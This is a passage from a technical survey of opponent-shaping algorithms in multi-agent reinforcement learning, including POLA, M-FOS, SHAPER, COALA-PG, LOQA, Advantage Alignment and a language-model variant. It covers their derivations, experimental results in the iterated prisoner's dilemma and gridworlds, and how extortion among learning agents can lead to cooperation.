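| Outer POLA, log-odds | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, mixed log-odds | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

With ordinary log-odds, LOLA learns tit-for-tat more cleanly than outer POLA does, so POLA's advantage here is that it copes better with other parameterisations. LOLA's difficulty with networks also depends on the payoffs. At f = 1.6, its network agents cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation, but at f = 1.1 they almost always defected. Outer POLA's network agents reciprocated at both values. With mixed log-odds, outer POLA did worse at f = 1.1, where agents cooperated only 29% of the time after DC. This may be because it still uses an ordinary gradient step to forecast the opponent's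 update.

The paper counted a run as tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the reward for full cooperation and cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the opponent defected. This test is lenient. Outer POLA's network agents cooperated 45% of the time after CD, so they often left a first defection unpunished. But they rarely resumed cooperating after mutual defection, so an agent with exactly the average probabilities in the table would cooperate in only about 4% of rounds against a constant defector.

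### Recurrent networks and the Coin Game

The paper next compared POLA-DiCE with LOLA-DiCE in an IPD where policies could depend on the whole history of play. The policies were recurrent networks, each episode lasted 50 rounds, and f was again 4/3. Over ten runs, POLA agents almost always learned to cooperate with each other, while LOLA agents often learned constant defection. POLA agents had not learned to cooperate unconditionally, because against an opponent that always defected they earned close to zero per round, the most a player can earn against that opponent. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain LOLA's failure, because the paper tested it with eight look-ahead rates and also with two look-ahead steps. POLA-DiCE used 1.5 times as many episodes per outer step, a difference the paper describes as too small to affect the conclusion.

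In the Coin Game, POLA agents picked up a larger share of coins of their own colour than LOLA agents and came close to the highest reward two cooperators can earn, 1/3 of a point per step. They also defended themselves against an opponent that took every coin. LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin, and their later training was very unstable. This does not directly contradict the 2017 result, in which LOLA agents mostly chose their own colour, because the newer experiment used corrected game code, LOLA-DiCE instead of the original estimator, shorter episodes and a different type of recurrent network.

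Later tests of POLA in this game were less favourable. *Best Response Shaping* trained six POLA agents with the published code. They earned 0.23 per step against each other, compared with 0.34 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector they earned −0.03, compared with −0.31 for an unconditional cooperator, so they retaliated effectively. But they could still be exploited. An opponent that used tree search to simulate many continuations of the game before each move earned more by sometimes defecting against them than it would have by always cooperating. The paper attributes this to POLA forecasting only a few of the steps an opponent may take to improve.

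Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, compared POLA's training time with that of their own method, which does not simulate the opponent's learning steps. On a 3 × 3 grid, using the same type of graphics processor, POLA needed 8 hours of training and LOQA needed 2. They also tested larger grids, with three runs per size and a limit of 10 hours for each POLA run. Their strictest test required agents to cooperate with each other and resist a constant defector. No POLA run passed it on any grid larger than 3 × 3, whereas all LOQA runs passed up to 6 × 6. Aghajohari and colleagues kept POLA's original settings for every grid size, so further tuning might improve its results.

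### Tuning and the model of the opponent

POLA-DiCE adds two penalty weights, β_in and β_out, and the number of outer steps to the settings of LOLA-DiCE. In the full-history IPD, results were similar for values of β_out from 30 to 200 but more sensitive to β_in and the inner step size. Suitable weights also depend on the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving both penalties. Lee and colleagues therefore scaled the penalty to each game's range of payoffs.

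How D weights the situations it averages over also matters. If the penalty weights situations by how often they occur, a rare situation contributes little to either the return or the penalty, so the policy can change there about as fast as elsewhere. Equal weights slow down learning in rare situations. POLA's results can therefore depend on the choice of penalty even if they do not depend on the parameterisation.

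POLA also keeps LOLA's assumption that the opponent is not shaping anyone. Player 1 expects player 2 to improve its own return against a fixed θ₁′, even when player 2 is another POLA agent. This assumption leads to losses in the tandem game, where a rider's policy is a force and the penalty can be β times the squared change in force. At β = 5, which corresponds to a gradient step size of 0.1, solving both problems exactly gives a resting point at x + y = 1.24, where the riders' average loss is 0.30, compared with 0.41 for two exact LOLA riders and zero for two naive riders. COLA addresses the incorrect prediction of the opponent's learning but defines consistency through gradient steps, so its updates still depend on the parameterisation. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* leaves a method that is both consistent and independent of parameterisation to future work.

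## Shaping over many learning steps

POLA makes an agent's forecast of its opponent's learning less dependent on how policies are parameterised, but the forecast still covers only a few learning steps. If an agent's current behaviour increases its return only after the opponent has updated a hundred times, the agent's update does not account for that gain.

The equipment-spending game, V₁ = −x²/2 + y and V₂ = xy − y²/2, shows how much return a player can lose by looking only one step ahead. Suppose player 2's true step size is 0.1. One extra unit of player 1's spending x raises player 2's output y by 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and almost 1 after a hundred. A LOLA agent that uses the true step size as its look-ahead rate counts only the effect of one step, so it settles at x = 0.1 with a return of 0.095. If player 1 instead chose a fixed x to maximise its average return over the next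 hundred steps, starting from y = 0, it would spend 0.91 and its return would approach 0.496, close to the maximum of 0.5.

A look-ahead rate of 1 would also solve this game, as the earlier analysis showed. But a larger rate would not help an agent whose best plan is to change its behavior over time, such as by rewarding an opponent until it cooperates and then exploiting it.

### Differentiating through a chain of updates

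*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Meta-MAPG, which extends the derivative to a chain of updates. All players play a batch of episodes, take a policy-gradient step, and repeat. Player 1 chooses only its starting parameters θ₁⁰ and then learns by ordinary gradients like everyone else. It chooses θ₁⁰ to maximise the sum of its expected returns after each update, averaged over the other players' possible starting policies.

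Let τᵏ be the play after k updates, πᵢ(τᵏ) the probability of player i's actions in it, and G player 1's return at the end of the chain. The gradient of the expected return is

E[G × (∇log π₁(τ⁰) + Σₖ ∇log π₁(τᵏ) + Σₖ ∇log π₂(τᵏ))],

where all derivatives are in θ₁⁰ and the sums run over the updates.

- ∇log π₁(τ⁰) is the ordinary score of the starting policy.
- Σₖ ∇log π₁(τᵏ) is the own-learning term. It accounts for how the start changes player 1's own later policies.
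- Σₖ ∇log π₂(τᵏ) is the peer-learning term. It accounts for how the start changes what player 2 learns.

The peer-learning term corresponds to LOLA's shaping term. The own-learning term has no counterpart in LOLA, which holds the agent's parameters fixed while the opponent updates. The own-learning term comes from Meta-PG, a 2018 method that treats the other players' learning as outside the agent's control.

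Kim and colleagues show what Meta-PG misses with the spiralling game, V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy. Take y = 1 and a step size of 0.1. After one update by both players, player 1's return is

(x + 0.1)(1 − 0.1x).

This is largest at x = 4.95, where it equals 2.55. Without the peer-learning term, player 1 treats the second factor as a constant and keeps raising x until that factor reaches zero at x = 10. Its return there is 0, less than the 0.1 it would get from x = 0. When Kim and colleagues ran this game, Meta-PG's performance also got worse during training, while Meta-MAPG converged to a winning strategy.

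Meta-MAPG needs the other players' parameters, or fitted models of them, while it trains. After training, it adapts its starting policy using only its own observations and rewards. However, Lu and colleagues report that the method reached only seven updates in the IPD, so they built M-MAML, a version with exact gradients, for a comparison over 100 updates. M-MAML learned a starting policy close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.25 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.28.

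Long chains of learning steps are difficult even with exact gradients, because the backward pass multiplies the derivative by 1 + η∇₂₂V₂ at each step. Over a hundred steps, the derivative grows about 13,800 times in a direction where this factor is 1.1 and shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size where the factor is 0.9.

*Meta-Value Learning* (2023) avoids the chain by learning a function that summarises it. For any pair of policies, the function V̂₁ estimates the discounted sum of player 1's returns over all the learning steps to come. Player 1 then updates by

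θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V̂₁(θ₁, θ₂),

which takes a single first derivative however far ahead the effects lie. To train V̂₁, the basic algorithm starts from fresh policies and lets every player follow the gradient of its own estimate for a number of steps. It then reduces the temporal-difference error, the gap between the estimate at one step and the current return plus the discounted estimate at the next. Because every player in this process uses the same rule, the forecasts are consistent in roughly the sense that COLA aims for. A second version of the algorithm draws the opponents' updates from whatever rule they really use.

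The method also has drawbacks similar to COLA's. Lee and colleagues note that it extorts naive learners in the IPD, but that it takes both players' parameters as input and has to be fitted to each game separately.

### The opponent's learning as part of the environment

M-FOS drops the derivative altogether. Lu and colleagues define a second game on top of the first, in which one move is a whole episode:

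| Element of the meta-game | What it is |
|---|---|
| State | Both players' policies in the last episode |
| Action | The agent's policy for the next episode |
| Reward | The agent's return in that episode |
| Transition | The opponent's learning update |

An agent in this meta-game faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It can learn by trial and error how the opponent updates, without knowing the update rule. In the IPD, a small network takes in the ten numbers that describe two memory-one policies and outputs the five numbers of the agent's next policy. It trains on meta-episodes of 100 opponent updates.

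Lu and colleagues trained this network in two ways: with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and with a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best. Their headline table takes the better result for each opponent. The separate results, with M-FOS's reward per round first, are less uniform:

| Opponent in the IPD | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with a genetic algorithm |
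|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

Against a naive learner, both versions did much better than LOLA, which earned about −1.3. But only the genetic algorithm version learned to exploit LOLA, while the PPO version cooperated with it.

The exploitation resembles zero-determinant extortion, a family of strategies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012. Such a strategy forces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs that favours the extortioner, while still making cooperation the opponent's best reply. One kind cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and always defects after the opponent defects. The opponent gains by cooperating as long as p is above 1/2. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner earns −p per round and the opponent earns 2p − 3. At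 p = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and both earn −1. At p = 5/7, the extortioner earns −0.71 and the opponent −1.57. As p falls towards 1/2, the payoffs approach −0.5 and −2.

Against any fixed strategy, an opponent that replies well earns at least −2, because it can always defect. M-FOS got its naive opponent down to −2.14 by changing policy between episodes. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection, and the learner's single gradient steps adapted too slowly. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that was given M-FOS's next policy and computed a near-best reply to it, M-FOS still earned −0.71, with payoffs close to an extortion line.

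The objective rewards exploitation, so two M-FOS agents need another way to reach cooperation. Training them together amounts to independent learning in the meta-game, which is unstable and depends heavily on initialization. Lu and colleagues therefore paired each agent only with naive learners at first, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs mostly played tit-for-tat and earned −1.01 each.

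In Chicken, the agent that commits first has the advantage. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update. Starting from a random policy, M-FOS swerved and lost, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

### Memory within and across episodes

Reading and writing whole policies is impractical when the policies are large networks. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues instead gave M-FOS the record of the last episode. One network condensed this record into a signal for a second network, which played the game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) merged the two networks into a single recurrent network, SHAPER, in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*.

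SHAPER distinguishes two kinds of memory, history and context. History is what has happened in the current episode, which an agent needs to reciprocate. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, as the opponent learned between them. A recurrent network normally clears its internal state when an episode ends, but SHAPER keeps it until the end of a trial, a series of episodes against one learning opponent, so the same memory holds both history and context. Evolution strategies update the network's weights only between trials, by perturbing them at random and moving them towards the perturbations that score well.

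Khan and colleagues tested whether context matters by clearing the state after every episode. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, SHAPER won 0.5 per round with context and 0 without it. With 100-round episodes, it won 0.5 with or without context, since a long episode reveals enough about the opponent's current policy. In an IPD where the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, SHAPER switched to exploiting the frozen policy and earned −0.8, compared with −1.25 without context.

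Against naive learners in a finite IPD, SHAPER earned −0.1 and its opponents −2.8, close to the payoffs for defecting against a constant cooperator. The outcome was very different in *IPD in the Matrix*, a gridworld where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet:

| Agent | Its reward per episode | Naive opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
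| SHAPER | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Naive learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Here shaping made both players better off. SHAPER did this partly by taking most of the defect coins early in a trial, which left its opponent little to collect except cooperate coins. This restricts what the opponent can do as well as what it learns, which isn't possible in the matrix games.

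Khan and colleagues also question whether the Coin Game is a good test of shaping. A practised agent can take every coin before a new opponent reaches one, which prevents the opponent from learning anything. The positions of players and coins also often reveal who has just defected. An agent with no memory scored 5.4 per episode, more than SHAPER's 4.6. M-FOS's win over PPO in this game, 44.3 to −24.6, is therefore weak evidence of long-term shaping.

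### A policy gradient for shaping learners

Evolution strategies score an entire trial with one number and ignore which actions led to that score. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues derived COALA-PG, a policy gradient that assigns credit to individual actions across the opponent's updates.

Real learners update on batches, which complicates shaping. Suppose player 2 plays B episodes in parallel with player 1, updates once on all of them, and repeats this M times. Player 1's parameters stay fixed, but its recurrent state carries over between episodes, so its behaviour can still change. Player 1's objective J is its total reward over a sequence of M episodes, averaged over the B parallel sequences.

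The probability of a complete sequence now also includes player 2's updates, but these do not depend on θ₁ once the moves are known. The update may be any function of the batch, and nothing has to differentiate it. The score-function argument then gives

∇J = E[(sum of all player 1's scores) × (total reward in all strands)/B].

This estimator is unbiased for the same reason as an ordinary policy gradient. It also uses player 2's actual step, sampled from a finite batch, which is the target Vuorio and colleagues argued for.

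Many products in this formula average zero, including those that pair a reward with later actions. Until player 2's next update, an action in one strand also cannot affect the others. Removing these products leaves each action's score multiplied by

(1/B) × (remaining reward in this episode + all reward after the next update, in every strand).

The weights on current and later reward affect which actions count as worthwhile. Suppose an action lowers player 1's current reward by c and influences player 2's update. Player 2 averages over B episodes, so one action moves the update by only about 1/B as much as a whole batch of such actions would. If the whole batch would raise player 1's later reward by g in each strand, the single action raises it by about g/B in each strand, or g in total, and is worthwhile if g exceeds c. COALA-PG compares g with c. If each strand counts only its own later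 reward, the comparison is between g/B and c, so with 16 strands g must exceed 16c. M-FOS's policy-gradient rule, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its public code, makes the same error because it averages later reward over strands but leaves the current episode at full weight.

COALA-PG estimates an objective much like LOLA-DiCE's, but without using second derivatives, if player 1's policy ignores earlier episodes and the simulated learners start from the other players' current parameters. Meulemans and colleagues concede that differentiating through the update gives more detailed information when the agent has an accurate model of the opponent. That information can be harmful if the model is inaccurate.

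### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied learning-aware agents in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. They added 2 to the usual payoffs, so mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. Agents trained only against naive learners became extortioners, even when they started from constant defection. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they became cooperative.

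The threshold for reciprocity explains why. An extortioner reciprocates cooperation just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile, so its opponent's gradient points towards more cooperation. When both players are extortioners, each pushes the other towards cooperating more. This also accounts for the success of the M-FOS training schedule, which moves from naive opponents to other M-FOS agents.

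The same thing happened when agents trained against a mixture of naive learners and one another. In a pool without naive learners, however, agents could not escape mutual defection. Their weights change only after a complete sequence, so no agent observes another learning, and an agent gains nothing by cooperating with a constant defector. In a mixed pool, a constant defector can do better by sometimes rewarding naive learners that cooperate, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but the agents that move away from it still cooperate fully with each other.

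This account also explains an odd result about LOLA. With exact gradients, and therefore no sampling noise, LOLA-DiCE agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead. The 20-step policy was extortionate against a new naive learner. With a short look-ahead, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one, which is itself an extortioner, so the agent also has an incentive to cooperate. After 20 simulated steps, the simulated opponent has become a compliant naive learner, and only the incentive to extort remains. Adding the ordinary gradient against the opponent's actual policy improved the results.

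Meulemans and colleagues reproduced the pattern with sampled play and recurrent networks. COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners first steered them away from defection, then exploited them towards the end of a sequence. In a pool of four learning-aware agents that met naive learners three quarters of the time, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another without being told whom they were facing. Agents using the M-FOS rule in the same networks all ended up defecting. When one COALA-PG agent and one M-FOS agent trained together in a mixed pool, both earned about 0.85, so the COALA-PG agent had shaped the other into cooperating.

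COALA-PG was also tested in CleanUp-lite, a small gridworld. Apples grow there only if somebody cleans a river, and players can freeze each other for a few steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and the players froze each other less. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly when they played with each other.

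### Inferring the co-player within an episode

Explicit naive learners may not be necessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent agents in an IPD of 100 rounds per episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy drawn at random. The agents did not know which they were facing, so they had to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt during the episode.

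An agent that adapts in this way behaves like a naive learner on a fast timescale, even though its weights don't change, and other agents can exploit it as they would a naive learner. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to random policies, and a new agent trained against it learned to extort it. When two extortioners were trained together, they moved towards cooperation, both during episodes and across weight updates. In the full mixture, where all of this happens at once, the learning agents ended up cooperating.

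Two ablations support this explanation. Agents that received the opponent's policy, or a label marking the opponent as another learner, had no need to infer anything and ended in mutual defection. Agents also defected when the pool contained no random policies.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and both cooperated in the mixture. One was a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict moves and rewards, used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and raised the probability of actions that did well in the simulation. The standard method was less dependable when two extortioners trained together outside the mixture. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back to defection. All of these experiments used the IPD, where identifying an opponent's strategy takes only a few rounds. This could be much harder in a game where a player's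 strategy is spread over long sequences of moves.

### Language-model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, puts both kinds of memory into the prompt: the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome. The players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and answer with one token per move. In each trial they play five episodes of 20 rounds in five parallel games. The opponent updates by PPO after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the trial.

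| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| IPD, shaper's payoffs altered | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, where the players' interests largely agree, shaping led both players to the better equilibrium. In the ordinary IPD, the shaper exploited the other player almost completely. The cooperative result in the last row depends on altered payoffs that make mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, so it does not show that a self-interested shaper would cooperate. A naive learner given a similar summary of past play did not produce these effects, which suggests that they come from the shaper's training and not just its extra information.

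The opponents' scores are surprisingly low. The opponent in the IPD would have earned at least 1.00 by always defecting, and the opponent in matching pennies would have broken even by tossing a coin. One likely reason is that a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting scores higher. The tests also paired each shaper with the opponent it had trained alongside. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained further shapers against opponents with different initial tendencies, and these all succeeded too, but that doesn't show that a finished shaper could steer a model it hadn't trained with.

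### The price of dropping derivatives

Model-free methods need a great deal of experience with the opponent's learning rule because they are not given the rule itself. Under the settings that Meulemans and colleagues list, a COALA-PG agent in the IPD plays 128 sequences per update, each with 16 strands of 20 ten-round episodes, for 3,000 updates. The total is about 1.2 billion rounds of a game with two actions. In CleanUp-lite, it is about 315 billion steps. The prediction-based agents of Weis and colleagues trained on 800,000 episodes, or 80 million rounds, but also simulated many more rounds inside their own model.

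Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, derived the first bound on how many samples an opponent-shaping method needs. Their method, R-FOS, replaces M-FOS's continuous meta-game with a grid of possible policies and treats each combination of state and action as maximally rewarding until it has tried it a set number of times. With high probability, it learns a policy close to the best shaping policy, apart from a constant error due to the grid. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game and with the number of players.

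The exponential comes from the size of the grid. With ten possible values for each probability, two memory-one policies in the IPD have 10¹⁰ combinations. Each combination allows 10⁵ choices of next policy, which makes 10¹⁵ pairs to explore. Fung and colleagues found that the number of samples needed did grow exponentially in experiments on matching pennies. But the bound is an upper limit for a learner that treats every grid point separately. M-FOS's networks generalise between similar policies, so they may need far fewer samples. The analysis also covers only the shaping of naive learners, not two shapers training against each other.

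Long sequences also make credit harder to assign, because the score becomes noisier with every round it covers. In the earlier coin-flipping example, the score's variance over 20 batches of 16 ten-round episodes would be 800. COALA-PG therefore uses a learned value function as a baseline. In *IPD in the Matrix*, M-FOS trained with PPO earned less than half as much as M-FOS trained with evolution strategies, and Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary training was effective over such long horizons.

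The designer also has to choose the training opponents, and the resulting agent may depend on that choice. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER and M-FOS separately against naive learners and then had them play each other in *IPD in the Matrix*. Two SHAPER agents earned about 16.5 each, as did two M-FOS agents, but when SHAPER played M-FOS they earned only 7.3 and 5.1. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train COALA-PG against LOLA because the comparison would be unfair. COALA-PG would play a series of new LOLA learners and could learn how they update, while no LOLA learner would observe an update of COALA-PG.

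Lee and colleagues made many such choices in training their update rule. They trained it over lifetimes of 100 matches by adding noise to each policy change the rule produced and reinforcing changes that led to higher later returns than in comparable lifetimes. The first training mixture was 40% self-play, 40% naive learners and 20% opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Over six further rounds, they trained opponents to exploit the current rule and added these to the mixture. In self-play, they credited both copies with the average of the two returns. This rewards joint gains directly, so cooperation between two copies of the rule is not evidence that self-interest alone would have produced it.

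## Shaping through the opponent's values, advantages or beliefs

M-FOS and COALA-PG avoid second derivatives, but they need a lot of play to learn how an opponent learns. An agent needs far less play if it assumes a simple rule for how the opponent responds. LOQA and Advantage Alignment assume that the opponent favours actions with higher expected returns, while belief-based shaping assumes that the opponent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. With these assumptions, the agent needs only first derivatives, but a false assumption can make it update in the wrong direction.

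### LOQA and the opponent's action values

Let Q₂(s, b) be player 2's expected discounted return if it takes action b in situation s and both players then follow their policies. LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, assumes that player 2 chooses its actions with probabilities

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all of player 2's actions b′. How player 1 reacts to b affects Q₂(s, b), so θ₁ affects player 2's predicted policy directly, without a simulated learning step.

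In player 1's policy gradient, each round contributes the advantage A₁ of the two players' joint action times

∇₁log π₁(a | s) + ∇₁log π₂(b | s).

The second term is normally zero, because player 2's network does not contain θ₁. Replacing π₂ with π̂₂ turns it into

∇₁Q₂(s, b) − Σ π̂₂(b′ | s) ∇₁Q₂(s, b′).

Player 1 can estimate ∇₁Q₂(s, b) for the action that player 2 took by multiplying player 2's later rewards by player 1's own scores. For the actions that player 2 did not take, the agent has only the output of a value network, which has no explicit dependence on θ₁. LOQA treats those values as constants, so their derivatives vanish and the term shrinks to

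(1 − π̂₂(b | s)) ∇₁Q₂(s, b).

The simplified IPD used earlier shows how LOQA relates to LOLA. Player 1 cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, and player 2 cooperates with probability y. Ignoring discounting, player 2's return changes by 2(p − q) − 1 if it cooperates instead of defecting, and LOQA uses this difference as player 2's log-odds of cooperating. The full derivative then gives a shaping term of 2y(1 − y)[2 − (p − q)] in p, and its negative in q. LOLA's shaping term is the same, but with the look-ahead rate η in place of y(1 − y). At y = 1/2, y(1 − y) is 1/4, twice the value needed to make player 1 cooperate more after cooperation. Treating the value of the untaken action as a constant halves this factor to 1/8, exactly the break-even value. Larger payoffs would favour reciprocity, since doubling them doubles the shaping term relative to player 1's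 own gradient.

In the memory-one IPD, Aghajohari and colleagues trained a LOQA agent for about 15 minutes on one GPU and obtained a policy resembling tit-for-tat, though its cooperation probabilities stayed some way from 0 and 1. The researchers suggest this is partly because the agent got little practice at retaliating once play settled into constant cooperation.

In the Coin Game, LOQA agents earned about 0.30 per step against each other and −0.05 against a constant defector, while two unconditional cooperators earned 0.35. The two-hour training time mentioned earlier for the 3 × 3 grid may be too high, because the paper's appendix gives 15 minutes. Across grid sizes, LOQA reached each performance threshold at least ten times sooner than POLA did, because it computes its update in hindsight from ordinary play. However, one of three LOQA runs missed the strictest threshold on a 7 × 7 grid,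 and the method requires a finite set of actions.

The softmax assumption was false in these experiments, since the opponents were networks trained by policy gradients. LOQA still worked, presumably because such learners do shift towards actions with higher returns. An opponent that has stopped learning does not shift, so a LOQA agent facing a fixed unconditional cooperator would wrongly model the cooperation as depending on its own reciprocity, and could miss the gains from defecting. The agent also needs the opponent's rewards to estimate Q₂, so a mistake about the opponent's payoffs can reverse the shaping term, as it can for LOLA.

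### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the same assumption, with a parameter β for how sharply player 2 favours better actions:

π̂₂(b | s) ∝ exp(β Q₂(s, b)).

The normalising sum is the same for every b, and player 1's advantage averages zero over the joint actions. Dropping the sum therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the shaping part of each round becomes

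β A₁ ∇₁Q₂(s, b).

The next step is to expand Q₂. Player 1's later actions change player 2's future return, and by the policy gradient theorem the derivative is a sum of player 2's later advantages, each multiplied by player 1's score in that round. Every shaping term thus pairs an advantage of player 1 with a later advantage of player 2. Grouping the pairs by the later round gives player 1 a modified advantage,

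A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ) A₂,ₜ,

where the inner sum runs over the rounds k before t. Player 1 uses A*ₜ in place of A₁,ₜ in an otherwise ordinary policy gradient. No derivative of player 2's policy or values remains.

The powers of γ in this formula do not quite follow from the derivation, which gives a plain sum of past advantages. Discounting the sum keeps it from growing with the length of the episode. Duque and colleagues' basic implementation instead divides the plain sum by the number of rounds so far, which worked better.

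The sign of the added product determines what happens to the action that player 1 has just taken:

| Player 1's past advantages | Player 2's current advantage | Effect on player 1's action | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

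Two players who choose at random in the IPD illustrate the effect. With the usual payoffs, each expects −1.5 per round. If player 1 cooperates in the second round, its own advantage averages −0.5 and player 2's averages +1. Leaving out discounting, the credit for cooperating is therefore −0.5 plus β times player 1's advantage in the first round:

| First round, player 1's move first | Player 1's advantage | Credit for cooperating next, β = 0 | Credit for cooperating next, β = 2 |
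|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| CD | −1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| DC | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

At β = 0, player 1 is a naive learner and cooperates less after every outcome. At β = 2, it cooperates more after player 2 has cooperated and less after player 2 has defected, as in tit-for-tat. CC and DC differ because the algorithm uses player 1's advantage for the one move it sampled, while the derivation uses the average over player 1's moves. As a result, gains from player 1's own defection also count as a good history.

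Proximal Advantage Alignment replaces the usual advantage A in PPO with the same modified advantage, A*. For each action, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one and maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. With several opponents, the method adds up their current advantages. It also requires a value function for each opponent, trained on that opponent's rewards.

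### Links to LOLA and to Nash equilibria

Duque and colleagues state that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment if player 2's scores for different actions and situations are orthogonal and have unit length. However, their proof holds player 2's expected step fixed when differentiating player 1's objective, so it yields the anticipation term, η ∇₁₂V₁ ∇₂V₂, but omits the shaping term. The simplified IPD supports the link better, because Advantage Alignment's expected shaping term there is LOLA's with η replaced by βy(1 − y).

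The Advantage Alignment paper also states that the method preserves Nash equilibria, because all the actions a player uses at an equilibrium are equally good and so have zero advantage. Each player's advantages are zero when averaged over the other's moves, but the update uses the advantages of joint actions, which can be nonzero when players randomise.

Hutter's game of Chicken is a counterexample. In a single round, it is an equilibrium for both players to swerve with probability 3/4, which gives each an expected payoff of 22.5. Playing this way every round is an equilibrium of the iterated game. After a round in which both swerved, player 1's past advantage is +7.5. Player 2's current advantage averages +10 if player 1 swerves again and −30 if player 1 goes straight. The alignment term therefore makes player 1 swerve more often after such rounds, and the players leave the equilibrium.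 As with LOLA, this is not necessarily a fault. The guarantee still holds at equilibria where neither player randomises.

### The experiments of 2024

Advantage Alignment agents with recurrent policies, trained on 16-round episodes of the IPD, learned a policy that was close to tit-for-tat when averaged over ten runs. In the Coin Game they performed about as well as LOQA agents. When Lee and colleagues reran both methods in 2026, neither reliably reproduced its published IPD policy.

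LOQA needs a sum over all the opponent's actions, which becomes an intractable integral when actions are continuous. Advantage Alignment doesn't need this sum, so Duque and colleagues tested it in a negotiation game with continuous actions, where each player claims between 0 and 5 of every item. An item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other, and the game scales down claims that exceed the supply. The players' combined reward is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more. PPO agents claimed as much as possible of everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards shared well but were exploited by selfish agents. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a player that always claimed the maximum. However, their training was unstable, and the results come from the best checkpoint of each run.

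The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents see only the pixels around them and pick apples, which stop growing back in a patch once all of them are picked. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94, both in the best of ten runs.

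The outcome in this game depended on β. At β = 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat as fast as possible. At β = 1, they guarded their own bushes and drove others away. At β = 2, they left enough apples on each bush for regrowth and earned the highest total reward when playing each other, but greedy agents exploited them. Setting β too high assumes an opponent more responsive than the real one, and these agents lost reward by showing restraint that the greedy agents did not reciprocate.

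### Training language models

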